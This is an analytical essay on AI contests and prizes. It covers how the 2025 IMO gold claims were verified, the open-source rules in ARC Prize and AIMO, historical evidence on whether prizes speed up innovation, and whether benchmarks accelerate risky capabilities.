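OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both models scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The evidence for the two results was different in kind.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students', and that the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof and required all three to agree. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with enough mathematical training could check them.

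Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the IMO's official grading covered only the submitted answers and did not validate Google's system or process. Google's model worked within the students' 4.5-hour limit, but Google had given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. OpenAI said that its model used no tools or internet access and was not built for the IMO. Neither company disclosed in its announcement how much computing it used.

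One of the IMO's graders went further in *IMO 2025* (2025), calling claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The grader, who did not name a company, argued that consulting a few individual coordinators was very different from going through channels that all the officials had endorsed. The president's public confirmation weakens this objection in Google's case. The grader also proposed that someone outside the AI companies should set and publish the test conditions, a proposal that would apply to both companies.

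The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce. OpenAI published on Saturday, soon after the award ceremony, and Google waited until Monday. Willison quotes both sides in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the IMO's board had asked labs to wait until the results were independently verified and the students had been recognized. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company to wait until after the ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date. OpenAI had earlier declined to enter a version of the contest that used Lean, a computer language for checking proofs.

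Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI was not part of the official arrangement and may not have known its terms. But early publication put pressure on everyone else. The grader recalled that employees of another AI company came to the celebration dinner with laptops and asked for their model's solutions to be graded on the spot. If the first company to announce gets most of the attention, companies have a reason not to wait for a careful check.

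### Tao's warning

Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, explained the problem by imagining different rules for a team of six students. The team leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions, let them use textbooks or have them work together. The leader might also collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. If none were good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could win gold under some of these altered rules. Tao therefore warned against comparing AI models with one another, or with students, unless someone other than the competitors controlled the conditions. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance.

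Silent withdrawal can have a large effect even when every published score is accurate. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 20% chance of reaching gold and announce only if they succeed. The chance that at least one announces a gold is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A reader who sees only the successes might conclude that leading models reach gold reliably, even though each attempt has an 80% chance of failing.

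*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post that quotes Tao's statement in full, accepts the objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models. Almost any high-school student would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao lists, so a model that produced five correct proofs must have considerable ability. This is a good answer to anyone who dismissed the results entirely. Choosing the best of many attempts works only if at least one is correct and somebody or something recognises it. Tao's warning still applies to claims about how reliable the models were, how much their success cost and which company was ahead.

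Organisers had tightened the arrangements by 2026. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received that year's IMO problems only after the students had taken the exam, that they had to submit their answers within a time limit, and that the organisers graded them. Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce perfect scores. These rules dealt with several of Tao's concerns, but companies still announce their own results, so the less successful ones can say nothing.

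The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, tried a stricter design for its AI track in August 2026. Companies had to register in advance and could enter at most three models each, including no more than one that was unavailable to the public (IOAI, 2026). They had to declare their tools, and humans could start a run but not correct the answers. Every entry appeared on the same leaderboard, but only models whose results the jury could reproduce could win awards. The best score among three equally good models overstates their ability by 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.0 for the best score among 27.

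Under the rules, IOAI would publish each model's percentile but not its score, so outsiders could not tell whether the top model had solved nearly everything or had only done slightly better than a weak field. Sponsors could enter two models free, while other companies paid €25,000 for a second. Companies could also nominate a representative to the jury, but the organisers had to approve each one and made the binding decisions themselves.

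### What an outsider can infer

| Arrangement | What the result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A company grades itself and publishes the answers, as OpenAI did at the IMO | The system produced these answers at least once, if the company describes the run honestly | The number of attempts, the cost and the usual score |
| Officials grade a voluntary entry, as with Google at the IMO | The answers meet the contest's standard | How the system produced them, and who tried and stayed silent |
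| Visitors vote on the best of many private versions, as on Chatbot Arena | Visitors like this version's answers, once enough new votes are in | How the rejected versions did, and whether the public gets the same model |
| A sponsor holds the problems and solutions, as with FrontierMath | The model can reach this score on problems its developer may have studied | How it would do on unfamiliar problems |
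| An independent organiser runs hidden problems, as AIMO and ARC Prize do | The model can reach this score on problems it probably hasn't seen, under stated conditions | Whether the developer had other models tested and dropped them |

Independent testing on hidden problems supports the strongest conclusions, but even there it would help to know how many versions the developer tried. With that number, readers could put an upper limit on luck's average contribution to the score. If a model scored 1,400 on Chatbot Arena as the best of 27 versions with 2,000 votes each, luck would account for at most about 16 points on average, and less if the versions differed in ability. Developers could publish the number of versions without revealing anything about how their models work.

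## What do rules that require publication gain and cost?

ARC Prize and AIMO each have an open-source rule, which requires winners to publish their code and methods to be paid. This lets outsiders rerun and study a winning program, which they cannot do with GPT or Claude. It also gives teams with valuable methods a reason to turn down the money or not enter.

### What winners must publish

ARC Prize teams must release their own code and methods under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose without giving credit. A company can therefore build a winner's own code into a closed product and publish nothing in return. Code that a team borrowed can have a stricter licence, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3, as long as the licence allows public sharing.

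| Contest | What a winner publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize 2024 | Code and methods | After seeing the private score |
| ARC Prize 2025 and 2026 | Code and methods | Before seeing the official private score |
| AIMO progress prizes | Code, methods, data and model parameters | By the time of the award |

Closed models can't run inside an entry, but teams can use them to prepare. Case and Danger, for example, acknowledge Claude's help with code and research. Open-weight models are allowed, and recent winners have relied on them. Frieder's system runs on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but uses a Qwen model instead of OpenAI's own.

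Open-weight developers usually don't publish their training data. Outsiders can rerun an entry built on such a model, but they can't retrain the model from scratch or check whether its training data included similar problems. AIMO's rule covers data, but a team can't publish training data that the model's developer hasn't shared.

The contest that AIMO Prize (2026) announced in June avoids this problem by allowing only "fully open" models, from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families. Their developers release the training data as well as the parameters, so anyone could search the data for problems like the six in the contest. But the rule excludes Qwen and gpt-oss, which strong entries in other contests have used, so the scores will be weak evidence of what the best open-weight models can do.

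Carnegie Mellon University describes AIMO's largest prize as $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach the IMO gold-medal standard in an approved competition. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, the model must write solutions that people can read and experts can grade, and its developers must have followed AIMO's sharing rules by the time of the award. The Google and OpenAI systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 would not have qualified, because neither company shared its model.

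### MindsAI turns down the prize

The best-known refusal to publish came in the 2024 ARC Prize, where the team MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not share its solution. The $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

The prize went to a program that solved about two fewer puzzles than the top entry on a private test of 100. That gap is far too small to show which program was better, so awarding the prize to the lower scorer did little harm to the contest as a measurement. The greater harm was that nobody outside MindsAI could study the top entry. ARC Prize (2024) announced that the best score had risen from 33% to 55.5% during the contest and that all the winners were open source and reproducible. Both statements were true, but the 55.5% was MindsAI's score and was not among the reproducible results.

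MindsAI's main technique was test-time training, which adapts the model to each puzzle separately. The program makes extra versions of the puzzle's example grids by rotating them or swapping colours, then briefly trains the network on these before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, 2024) reports that rival teams reinvented the method. MindsAI's secrecy therefore made others repeat the work but only briefly kept the technique from them.

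Some critics had expected the prize to be too small to persuade a company to publish. ARC Prize's *day 1 update* acknowledged the objection that $1 million was tiny compared with the value of a method that led to AGI. It answered in part that the organisation is a nonprofit devoted to open AGI, which explains why ARC Prize wants openness but gives companies no reason to share their methods. After the contest, Chollet accepted that the smaller yearly prizes had not been enough to persuade well-funded startups to share their work.

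### Publishing before the score is known

In 2024 a team could see its private score before deciding whether to publish. The live ranking used the private puzzles, and Chollet estimates that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them over the years. In 2025 the live ranking switched to the semi-private puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues began requiring teams to publish their solutions before learning their official private scores.

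The change affects who will publish. Let P be the prize, q the team's estimate of its chance of winning, R the value of the publicity and V the value of keeping the method secret. A team that cares only about these will publish if

q × P + R > V.

Suppose the prize is $25,000, secrecy is worth $15,000 and publicity is worth nothing. Under the 2024 rule, a team that had already seen it was first would publish, because it was almost certain to win the prize. Under the 2025 rule, a team with a 40% chance of winning would expect only $10,000 from publishing, so it would keep its method secret. The new rule therefore makes publishing less attractive to teams with valuable methods. But teams that publish and then lose have already shared their code, which they would have had little reason to do in 2024.

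MindsAI, by then competing with the research company Tufa Labs, did publish in 2025 and came third. Another company, Giotto.ai, may have chosen not to publish. It is first, with 27.08%, in a list of high scores that Chollet and colleagues apparently took from the live ranking during the 2025 contest, but it is not among the five paid winners. A bad result on the private puzzles probably doesn't explain this, because Giotto.ai would have had to fall more than 20 points to finish below the fifth-placed team, and the largest drop among the three other teams on both lists was 5.4 points. Giotto.ai may instead have missed some other condition for a prize.

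ARC Prize has since increased the reward for publishing. First place on ARC-AGI-2 was worth $25,000 in 2025 and $75,000 in 2026. ARC Prize also removes teams from the 2026 contest if they are eligible for a prize but don't open-source their solutions. Larger prizes should do most to persuade individuals and small teams to publish. A startup that hopes to sell its method for millions would still have good reason to keep it secret.

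For some companies, V is small or negative. NVIDIA sells the processors that most AI programs run on, so it benefits when others adopt its methods. After its team won AIMO's second contest, NVIDIA added the team's improvements to its public software and planned to release the dataset and models. It also used data and techniques from the project to train its Llama Nemotron Ultra model.

### Paying teams to publish early

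If teams publish only at the end of a contest, nobody can build on their work until the next one. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore added two milestone prizes in 2026, for the best open-source entries on 30 June and 30 September. The first round paid $37,500 to three entries, which ARC Prize describes:

- The Duck, by Tufa Labs, came first. It turns the state of the game into Python variables. A Qwen model writes and runs short pieces of code to examine the board, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats.
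- Reki came second. It shows pictures of the last few frames to Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B, which returns a short plan and up to four moves. Hand-written rules stop it from clicking on kinds of objects that never respond.
- forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, came third with the same Gemma model and a similar design. It can also propose several moves and choose between them.

The published code gave readers information that the scores could not. The best run of forge had its extra machinery turned off, so the feature that most distinguished forge from Reki did not contribute to forge's score. Each component of Reki has an on-off switch, so anyone can measure how much it helps. Murad also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard.

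The first round had three winners, but their entries were less varied than one might expect, because Reki and forge both started from a template that ARC Prize supplied. ARC Prize then invited newcomers to copy a template or one of the winning entries. Copying helps more people get a working program quickly, but it probably also steers them towards the same few designs.

Tufa Labs kept its lead after publishing early and went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 track. That is only one case, and the team may have saved its best ideas for the final entry. The milestone prize was small compared with the $700,000 Grand Prize, so any team with a real chance of winning it had a strong incentive to hold ideas back.

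### Who used the published work?

The ARC contests provide good evidence that entrants build on one another's code. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner, NVARC, extended the ARChitects' published program from 2024. In 2026 Nguyen and Trinh used the NVARC team's released parameters and code in their experiments, and Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with their own. Ideas have also moved between AIMO contests, as with the GenSelect method that Yoshihara's team considered.

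How much this raised the scores is less clear. Nguyen and Trinh gained far more by switching to a newer Qwen model than by improving NVARC's model. Qwen's developers released that newer model without competing for the prize or being bound by its rules. Published contest code probably saved teams a lot of time, but it does not seem to have been the main cause of the large gains in 2026.

Publication also lets outsiders check a result. For example, Nguyen and Trinh ran the NVARC model repeatedly and showed how much its score varied, which the single official score could not show. A reader can also spot crude cheating, such as a stored list of moves. Answers that a network has memorised are much harder to find because they are spread over millions or billions of parameters. Someone has to run the program on new puzzles to detect them.

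### Late entries and copied notebooks

Open-source rules may encourage teams to hide their progress until the deadline. NVARC is missing from the 2025 list that Giotto.ai leads, so it either was scoring below 10.42% or had not yet submitted when ARC Prize compiled the list. It finished with 24.03%. The team could have been hiding its work, but it could also have started late or improved quickly. In 2026 Frieder's paper appeared on 4 December, the day ARC Prize announced the results, and Nguyen and Trinh's appeared in November, when the contest was over or about to close. Teams are also busy before a deadline, so the timing does not prove secrecy.

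Voluntary sharing during a contest causes a different problem. Kaggle users can publish notebooks of runnable code, which others can copy and submit. The luckiest copies can then finish ahead of a better program.

Suppose many teams had submitted Nitarach's AIMO 3 program, which had a mean score of 39.3. Even if each entry's score were the average of two runs, the best of 100 copies would typically score about 42.3, and the best of 1,000 about 43.2. A team that wrote a better program and scored 42 would finish behind about 12 of the 1,000 copies.

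These figures show what copying could do but don't measure how common it was. Much of the evidence on copying comes from competitors' own accounts, such as Nakago's explanation of the AIMO 3 results. Kaggle hosts the notebooks, so it could count near-identical entries and report how many received each score. An organiser could also run each distinct program several times and give every copy the same average score. This would prevent one copy from outranking another by luck, without discouraging sharing.

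### Secret tests and open programs

Keeping the test secret and requiring entrants to publish their programs make each other more useful. The organiser can vouch for a score, and anyone can investigate the program that produced it. If the test were public, a team could publish a program that contained the answers, and its score would be meaningless even though everyone could reproduce it. If both the test and the program were secret, outsiders would have a trustworthy score but no way to find out what produced it.

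Each team already has to give the organiser a complete working program to run offline. Publishing that program doesn't reveal the private puzzles, because the team never saw them. Outsiders can't reproduce the official private score without those puzzles, but they can test the program on public puzzles or on new ones they write.

Closed models don't fit this arrangement, so in 2024 ARC Prize ran a separate leaderboard for them, using 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on it, almost the same as the ARChitects' score in the main contest. Berman's code was also open source, but programs on the separate leaderboard could depend on a company continuing to offer the same model, whereas anyone can download everything the ARChitects' program needs.

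### Two bodies of evidence

A post on the forum LessWrong, *francois chollet inadvertently limits his claim on arc agi*, argued that this made the contest a measure of what open-source AI could do. If the big companies had much better AI than the public, the prize could go unclaimed even though a machine existed that could win it. This view soon gained support when OpenAI's o3-preview far outscored the best open entry of 2024.

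Contest results and company results are now mostly recorded separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists Kaggle entries in their own category. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes an offline ARC-AGI-3 system called SARBLOH, makes the same division. It groups SARBLOH with The Duck and Reki, which ran on the hidden games with one processor and a nine-hour limit. The other group contains systems that use commercial models and were tested on the public games without those limits. SARBLOH's score of 16.53 on the hidden games therefore can't be compared directly with scores in the second group.

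First Proof's October test suggests that the results of open systems don't show what closed ones can do, even allowing for a fixed delay. A closed system solved nine problems there, while an open-weight one that used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved none. Reviewers thought the open-weight system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind. First Proof contrasts this with the lag of roughly four months that Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May.

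Organisers can still make closed models less opaque. First Proof published every system's solutions along with the source code, referee reports, costs and logs, so mathematicians can see where a proof by GPT-6 Astra succeeds or fails. It was able to do this because it doesn't reuse its problems. ARC Prize can't publish a model's full attempts at the hidden puzzles without giving the puzzles away, though it could release the attempts when it retires a test.

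The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has a milder requirement than open source. Its 2026 rules for the AI track rank models that the public cannot use but make them ineligible for awards (IOAI, 2026). A company can therefore win without publishing its model's parameters, as long as people can send the model their own questions. Outsiders can then test a winner on new problems, but only while the company keeps the same version available.

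## Do prizes make AI progress faster?

Prizes probably speed up work on the tasks they set, but there is much less evidence that current ones have made frontier AI advance faster. A prize could speed up frontier progress by providing money, drawing attention to a problem, giving researchers a clear target with regular scores, or leading to published methods and data that other people reuse. The ARC Prize does all four, which makes their effects hard to separate.

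The effect of a prize on the date of a discovery is

time saved = date without the prize − date with the prize.

We never know when a prize-winning result would have come without the prize, only when it did come. Challenge Works (2026), a prize organiser, acknowledges that systematic evidence on whether innovations would have happened anyway is "still emerging". One reason is that organisers design each prize for a particular problem, so two prizes are rarely similar enough to compare.

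### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a yearly show where inventors entered ploughs, reapers and steam engines in competition. It announced a year in advance which kinds of machine could win prizes. Between 1839 and 1939 it received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compared the prizes with records of more than 900,000 British patents.

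A simple comparison could mislead, because the society might have offered prizes for machines that were already improving quickly. From 1856 to 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year cycle. One year was for working the soil, the next for growing and harvesting crops, and the third for processing them. The society had set this cycle in 1855, so later inventions could not influence it. For these years, the researchers estimated

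expected patents = e^(β × medals + other effects),

where the other effects allow for the kind of machine, the year and each kind's own trend. One more medal multiplies the expected number of patents by e^β. For gold medals β was 0.148, which means about 16% more patents for that kind of machine in the year of the show. Doubling the prize money added less than 1%.

Inventors do not seem to have neglected other machines to compete for the prizes. People who never entered the contests also took out more patents for the machines that carried a medal, perhaps because they took the society's choice as a sign of where improvements would sell.

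These results are not very solid. Over the whole century, the prizes had no clear effect on patents. From 1853 to 1880, a period that includes the whole three-year cycle, the estimate for a gold medal was slightly negative, with a 95% range of roughly −9% to +7%. This is surprising because the researchers expected estimates from outside the cycle to be too high. The cycle gave inventors longer notice, which may have made the prizes more effective. But the society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years with data, so a few unusual shows could have produced the result. Brunt and colleagues also acknowledge that some inventors may have delayed a patent until their kind of machine came up for a prize.

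Winners could advertise the society's approval to farmers, which was probably worth more to them than the cash. A cash prize was about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. Doubling the number of cash prizes attracted about 23% more entrants, but making each prize larger did not attract more.

*Prestige and Profit* reaches a less favourable conclusion about an older body, the Royal Society of Arts. It examines several thousand prizes from 1750 to 1850 and finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The rules may explain much of the difference. The Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. The open-source rules of ARC and AIMO are closer to those of the Society of Arts, and MindsAI made much the same choice as those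 inventors when it gave up a prize to keep its method secret.

Awards for past work may also draw attention to a subject. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) found that research topics were over 30% more productive five to ten years after an associated prize. It found no evidence that extra funding explained the growth, which suggests that prestige mattered more. However, prize committees may be good at picking topics that are about to grow, and statistical controls can only partly rule this out.

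### What large prizes buy

In economic theory, a well-designed prize encourages useful effort with as little waste as possible. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) tested this theory on the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They interviewed and surveyed the teams and watched the main events.

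The contest drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). Together they spent far more than the prize was worth, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many said they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive. Fiona Murray argues that having a hundred teams work on the same problem is useful when nobody knows what the solution will look like, though an economist might see the duplication as wasteful.

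Murray and colleagues found that real prizes also differ from the theory in how hard they are to specify and manage. The car contest began with one class and one race, but the organisers later had to split it into two divisions and add two more races.

Running a contest is expensive. If all 98,208 entries to the 2026 ARC Prize had used their full computing allowance, they would have cost between $4.4 million and $4.9 million to run, more than twice the prize pool.

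Supporters of prizes often point to the private money they attract. According to Kay's *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, the company that won the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight spent about $30 million. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, guesses that the average prize of at least $100,000 attracts two to ten times its value.

Contests can also attract a great deal of cheap labour. If each of the 8,466 teams in the 2026 ARC contests had spent only 100 hours, the total would have been about 847,000 hours, and the $2 million prize pool would have paid about $2.40 an hour. Neither figure measures how much research the contests added, because some of these people would have worked on AI anyway, and a few might have worked on something more useful.

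### What a public leaderboard adds

Competitors for a prize can also learn how they are doing. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studies how a Kaggle contest changes when teams cannot see one another's scores. Seeing that a rival is ahead might make a team work harder or give up, so theory alone cannot settle the question.

Lemus and Marshall first examined 57 large Kaggle contests, with an average of 894 teams and about $30,500 in prizes. All had a public leaderboard, so they couldn't be compared directly with contests that lacked one. Lemus and Marshall therefore built a model in which each team repeatedly weighs the cost of another submission against its chance of winning. They estimated the costs and the teams' abilities from the real contests, then calculated what the teams would have done if they had seen only their own scores.

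In the model, a leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from stronger teams. But in about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score, because teams that fall behind can become discouraged.

They also ran an experiment with 220 students, randomly assigned to 44 contests of five people each. Half the contests had a leaderboard. The students had ten days to predict the missing values of a mathematical function, and the winner of each contest received a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 submissions, compared with about 8 for the others. The average best score was 0.057 higher with a leaderboard, a large difference given that the average across all the contests was 0.192.

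This experiment is good causal evidence that showing scores increases effort, but weaker evidence that the resulting programs are better. In the model, each submission's score is a random draw, so part of the 1.7% could be the winner's curse, which grows with the number of submissions. Both groups of students could also win a prize, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of holding a contest compared with holding none.

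In a later study, *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) used another model and another randomised trial, and found that prizes linked to progress during a contest can significantly improve the outcome. ARC's milestone prizes work similarly, but they also require teams to publish early.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

DARPA's driverless vehicle races, held between 2004 and 2007, are probably the best example of a prize speeding up AI. The American military wanted vehicles that could carry supplies through dangerous areas without a driver, but years of ordinary contracts had produced little. In *The Brilliance within DARPA*, Kohn quotes Sebastian Thrun, who later helped lead Stanford's team, as saying that most of the prototypes contractors used to show crashed or broke down within the first half mile.

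In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the first team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. The best vehicle drove 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford won $2 million. In 2007 six vehicles completed a course through a mock city, where they had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars. DARPA (2014) acknowledged that the races' effects on later technology are not easy to quantify.

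The links to later work are unusually clear. In 2009 Google asked Thrun to start a driverless car project, which later became Waymo. New Equipment Digest reports that Thrun's first hires had all taken part in the 2007 race. One of them, Chris Urmson, had competed for Carnegie Mellon. Urmson writes in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that Google's cars built on several ideas from the races, including detailed maps and machine learning with laser sensors. A new sensor at the 2007 race used 64 lasers on a spinning head to take more than a million distance measurements a second.

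It is less clear what would have happened without the races. Urmson writes that much of the research on automated road driving had faded after a successful demonstration in 1997, and that the announcement of the prize revived the field. But the earlier research had already produced vehicles that drove thousands of miles with the help of a neural network, and car companies were slowly turning parts of it into features such as lane-keeping. Other things improved at the same time. For example, high-resolution aerial images had only recently become available, and several of the successful teams used them to plan their routes.

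The jump from 7.5 miles to 132 in eighteen months suggests that most of the necessary technology already existed in 2004. The task was therefore just beyond what was possible, as Shieber thought a sensible prize required. The races probably let Google start in 2009 with an experienced team and may have saved several years, but driverless cars would probably have been developed without them.

The prize money was a small part of this. DARPA paid out $5.5 million across the three races, and military contractors had already received public money to work on the same problem. The races added a test that nobody could pass by persuasion alone, and brought in students, engineers and off-road racers who would not normally have worked for DARPA.

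### ImageNet and AlphaFold

Two other breakthroughs came from contests in which prize money hardly mattered. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a deep neural network now called AlexNet. Teams could submit five guesses at the category of each photograph. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the second-placed team. Within two years nearly all the leading entries used similar networks.

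The kind of network the Toronto team used dates from the 1980s. Other researchers had used graphics processors to train similar networks and won smaller image-recognition contests in 2011, and deep networks were also improving speech recognition. The shift to deep learning would probably have come within a few years anyway. ImageNet's main contribution was its 1.2 million labelled training photographs, which made it practical to train such a large network. Its creators could have published the photographs without a contest, but the contest made AlexNet's lead very hard for sceptics to dismiss.

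CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, pays no prize, so it comes closer to separating the effect of a target from the effect of money. Its organisers have run a test every two years since 1994, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams predict each protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, accurate enough to compete with laboratory methods for many proteins.

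DeepMind evidently did not need prize money to enter CASP. CASP gave it a respected measure of progress and a way to prove success, which may have made the problem more attractive to a company looking for a scientific achievement. But a clear target was not enough on its own, since CASP had run for 24 years before DeepMind first entered in 2018, and progress had been slow for much of that time.

AlphaFold also depended on better neural networks, a lot of computing power and about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had made public over several decades. Earlier CASP entrants had published useful ideas, such as comparing related proteins to work out which parts of a protein touch. CASP probably helped AlphaFold arrive sooner, but the public database was more important, because DeepMind could have invented another test much more easily than it could have replaced the data.

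### Who reuses the work of AIMO and ARC winners?

AIMO has the clearest record of reuse outside its contests. The winners of the first contest released NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The AI company Hugging Face later used problems from an updated version to make OpenR1-Math-220k, a training set for reasoning models. About half of the 59,000 questions that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere first collected for their s1 model came from NuminaMath. The second contest led to NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning, a dataset with 540,000 problems, which Hugging Face used in training its SmolLM3 model.

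NVIDIA would probably have published more data like this without a prize, because it had released large mathematics datasets under the name OpenMathInstruct before its team won. The contest more likely made a difference to NuminaMath, because Numina was a new, small organisation and the contest gave it money, publicity and a deadline.

The third contest suggests that prize-driven work mattered less than AI companies' work for other reasons. According to Nitarach, the first winners had their model attempt each problem 48 times and took a vote, and the second winners trained their own model on the 540,000 problems. Nitarach did no training and used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already released. The model still averaged about five points more than the previous winner had scored, though on different problems. OpenAI was not competing and did not build the model for AIMO. But it has not published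 its training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that data from earlier AIMO winners helped.

The evidence that ARC has sped up progress is weaker. ARC Prize says that its puzzles have "catalyzed" several open-source methods based on refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. Chollet and colleagues predicted that AI companies would adopt general versions of these loops. But AI coding agents were already running tests and correcting their code in much the same way, so even if the companies adopt such loops, it will be hard to show that they got the idea from ARC.

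Test-time training, the technique that MindsAI used, is a better example. Researchers at MIT won one of ARC's 2024 paper awards for work on it. They also tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied language tasks, where it raised a model's score from 50.5% to 57.8%. ARC helped to develop and spread the technique but did not create it, since it is older than the prize. Most other documented reuse has been by people working on ARC itself.

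### Two million dollars against a developer's budget

Prize money is small compared with what the leading AI companies spend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The ARC Prize's $2 million pool is less than 2% of that. Even if the prize attracted ten times its value in private spending, the top of Rethink Priorities' range, that $20 million would be about a fifth of what GPT-4 cost to train.

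A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a year or more of work by an individual or a small team, so prize money could speed up open-source research while making almost no difference to the frontier. The 2026 ARC results fit this description, although newer Qwen models also contributed a lot to the improvement in offline programs.

Attention and a clear target are more plausible influences on the leading companies than prize money, since all four developers that reported ARC scores in 2025 did so without any chance of a prize. Even if comparison with rivals made them work harder on the puzzles, AI as a whole may not have advanced faster. A company may have moved researchers from another problem, or its models may have become better at ARC without improving much at anything else.

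Of the four routes, a clear target with regular public scores has the strongest evidence, at least for increasing effort on the chosen task. Reuse of published work is well documented in open-source AI, but its effect on the frontier is unknown. Attention probably matters too, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of the target. The case for money is weakest, except where it lets people study a problem they could not otherwise afford to.

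Organisers could test this by copying the agricultural society's cycle. A foundation could prepare six equally difficult sets of tasks, publish examples from each, and draw lots to decide which three would carry a prize that year. It would then test the same AI systems on hidden items from all six. Faster progress on the three prize sets would show that the prize had directed effort. To find out whether AI had improved more generally, the foundation would also have to check whether methods developed for those sets raised scores on the other three.

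## Do prizes speed up risky capabilities while claiming only to measure them?

The best-known prize organisers say openly that they want to speed up AI. ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals for 2026, and Chollet and colleagues had the same goal in 2025. AIMO Prize exists to "spur the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically". In January 2025, ARC Prize co-founders Chollet and Mike Knoop wrote that, unlike most benchmarks for leading models, "we are not trying to measure AI risk", and that they wanted to inspire progress instead (ARC Prize (2025)).

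Organizers of newer contests often say they aim both to measure AI capability and to advance it. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues describe a 2026 contest they ran "to measure and advance AI reasoning skills", using unseen puzzles about unfamiliar languages. The jury of that year's linguistics olympiad graded the answers, and one leading model performed at gold-medal level.

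So it is mostly wrong to accuse these organisers of speeding up AI while claiming only to measure it. Speeding up AI could still be a bad idea, even if they are open about it.

### When a measurement becomes a target

The charge fits better when a project is presented as measurement and developers then work to raise the score, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Its creators offered it to scientists and policymakers as a common reference point, and developers soon used it in advertising. xAI, for instance, featured Grok 4's score prominently when it launched the model in July 2025. FrontierMath is a stronger case because OpenAI paid for many of the problems and had their solutions.

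ARC Prize has moved between measuring AI progress and guiding it. In June 2024 it wanted its puzzles to be a "trusted public barometer of progress towards AGI" (ARC Prize (2024)). Seven months later it wanted them to be a standard for "measuring and guiding" AGI. In an earlier interview, Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, Knoop said that benchmarks let a society measure progress and set goals, and that he would love to see developers report ARC scores in their model cards. Four leading developers were doing so by the end of 2025.

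Developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it much more capable in general. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on Chatbot Arena data, it won far more Arena-style comparisons but did no better on a test of general knowledge. If this is typical, the danger of a popular benchmark depends mainly on the skill it tests. Getting better at breaking into computers might cause direct harm, unlike getting better at coloured-grid puzzles.

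### The case for concern

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, proposes a checklist that researchers can use to judge whether their own work speeds up risky capabilities. Researchers using it explain how their project improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and how it might hasten catastrophic risks. They also state whether the project advances any of a long list of general abilities, including reasoning, planning, efficiency and sequential decision-making, and whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts how well people do at the task.

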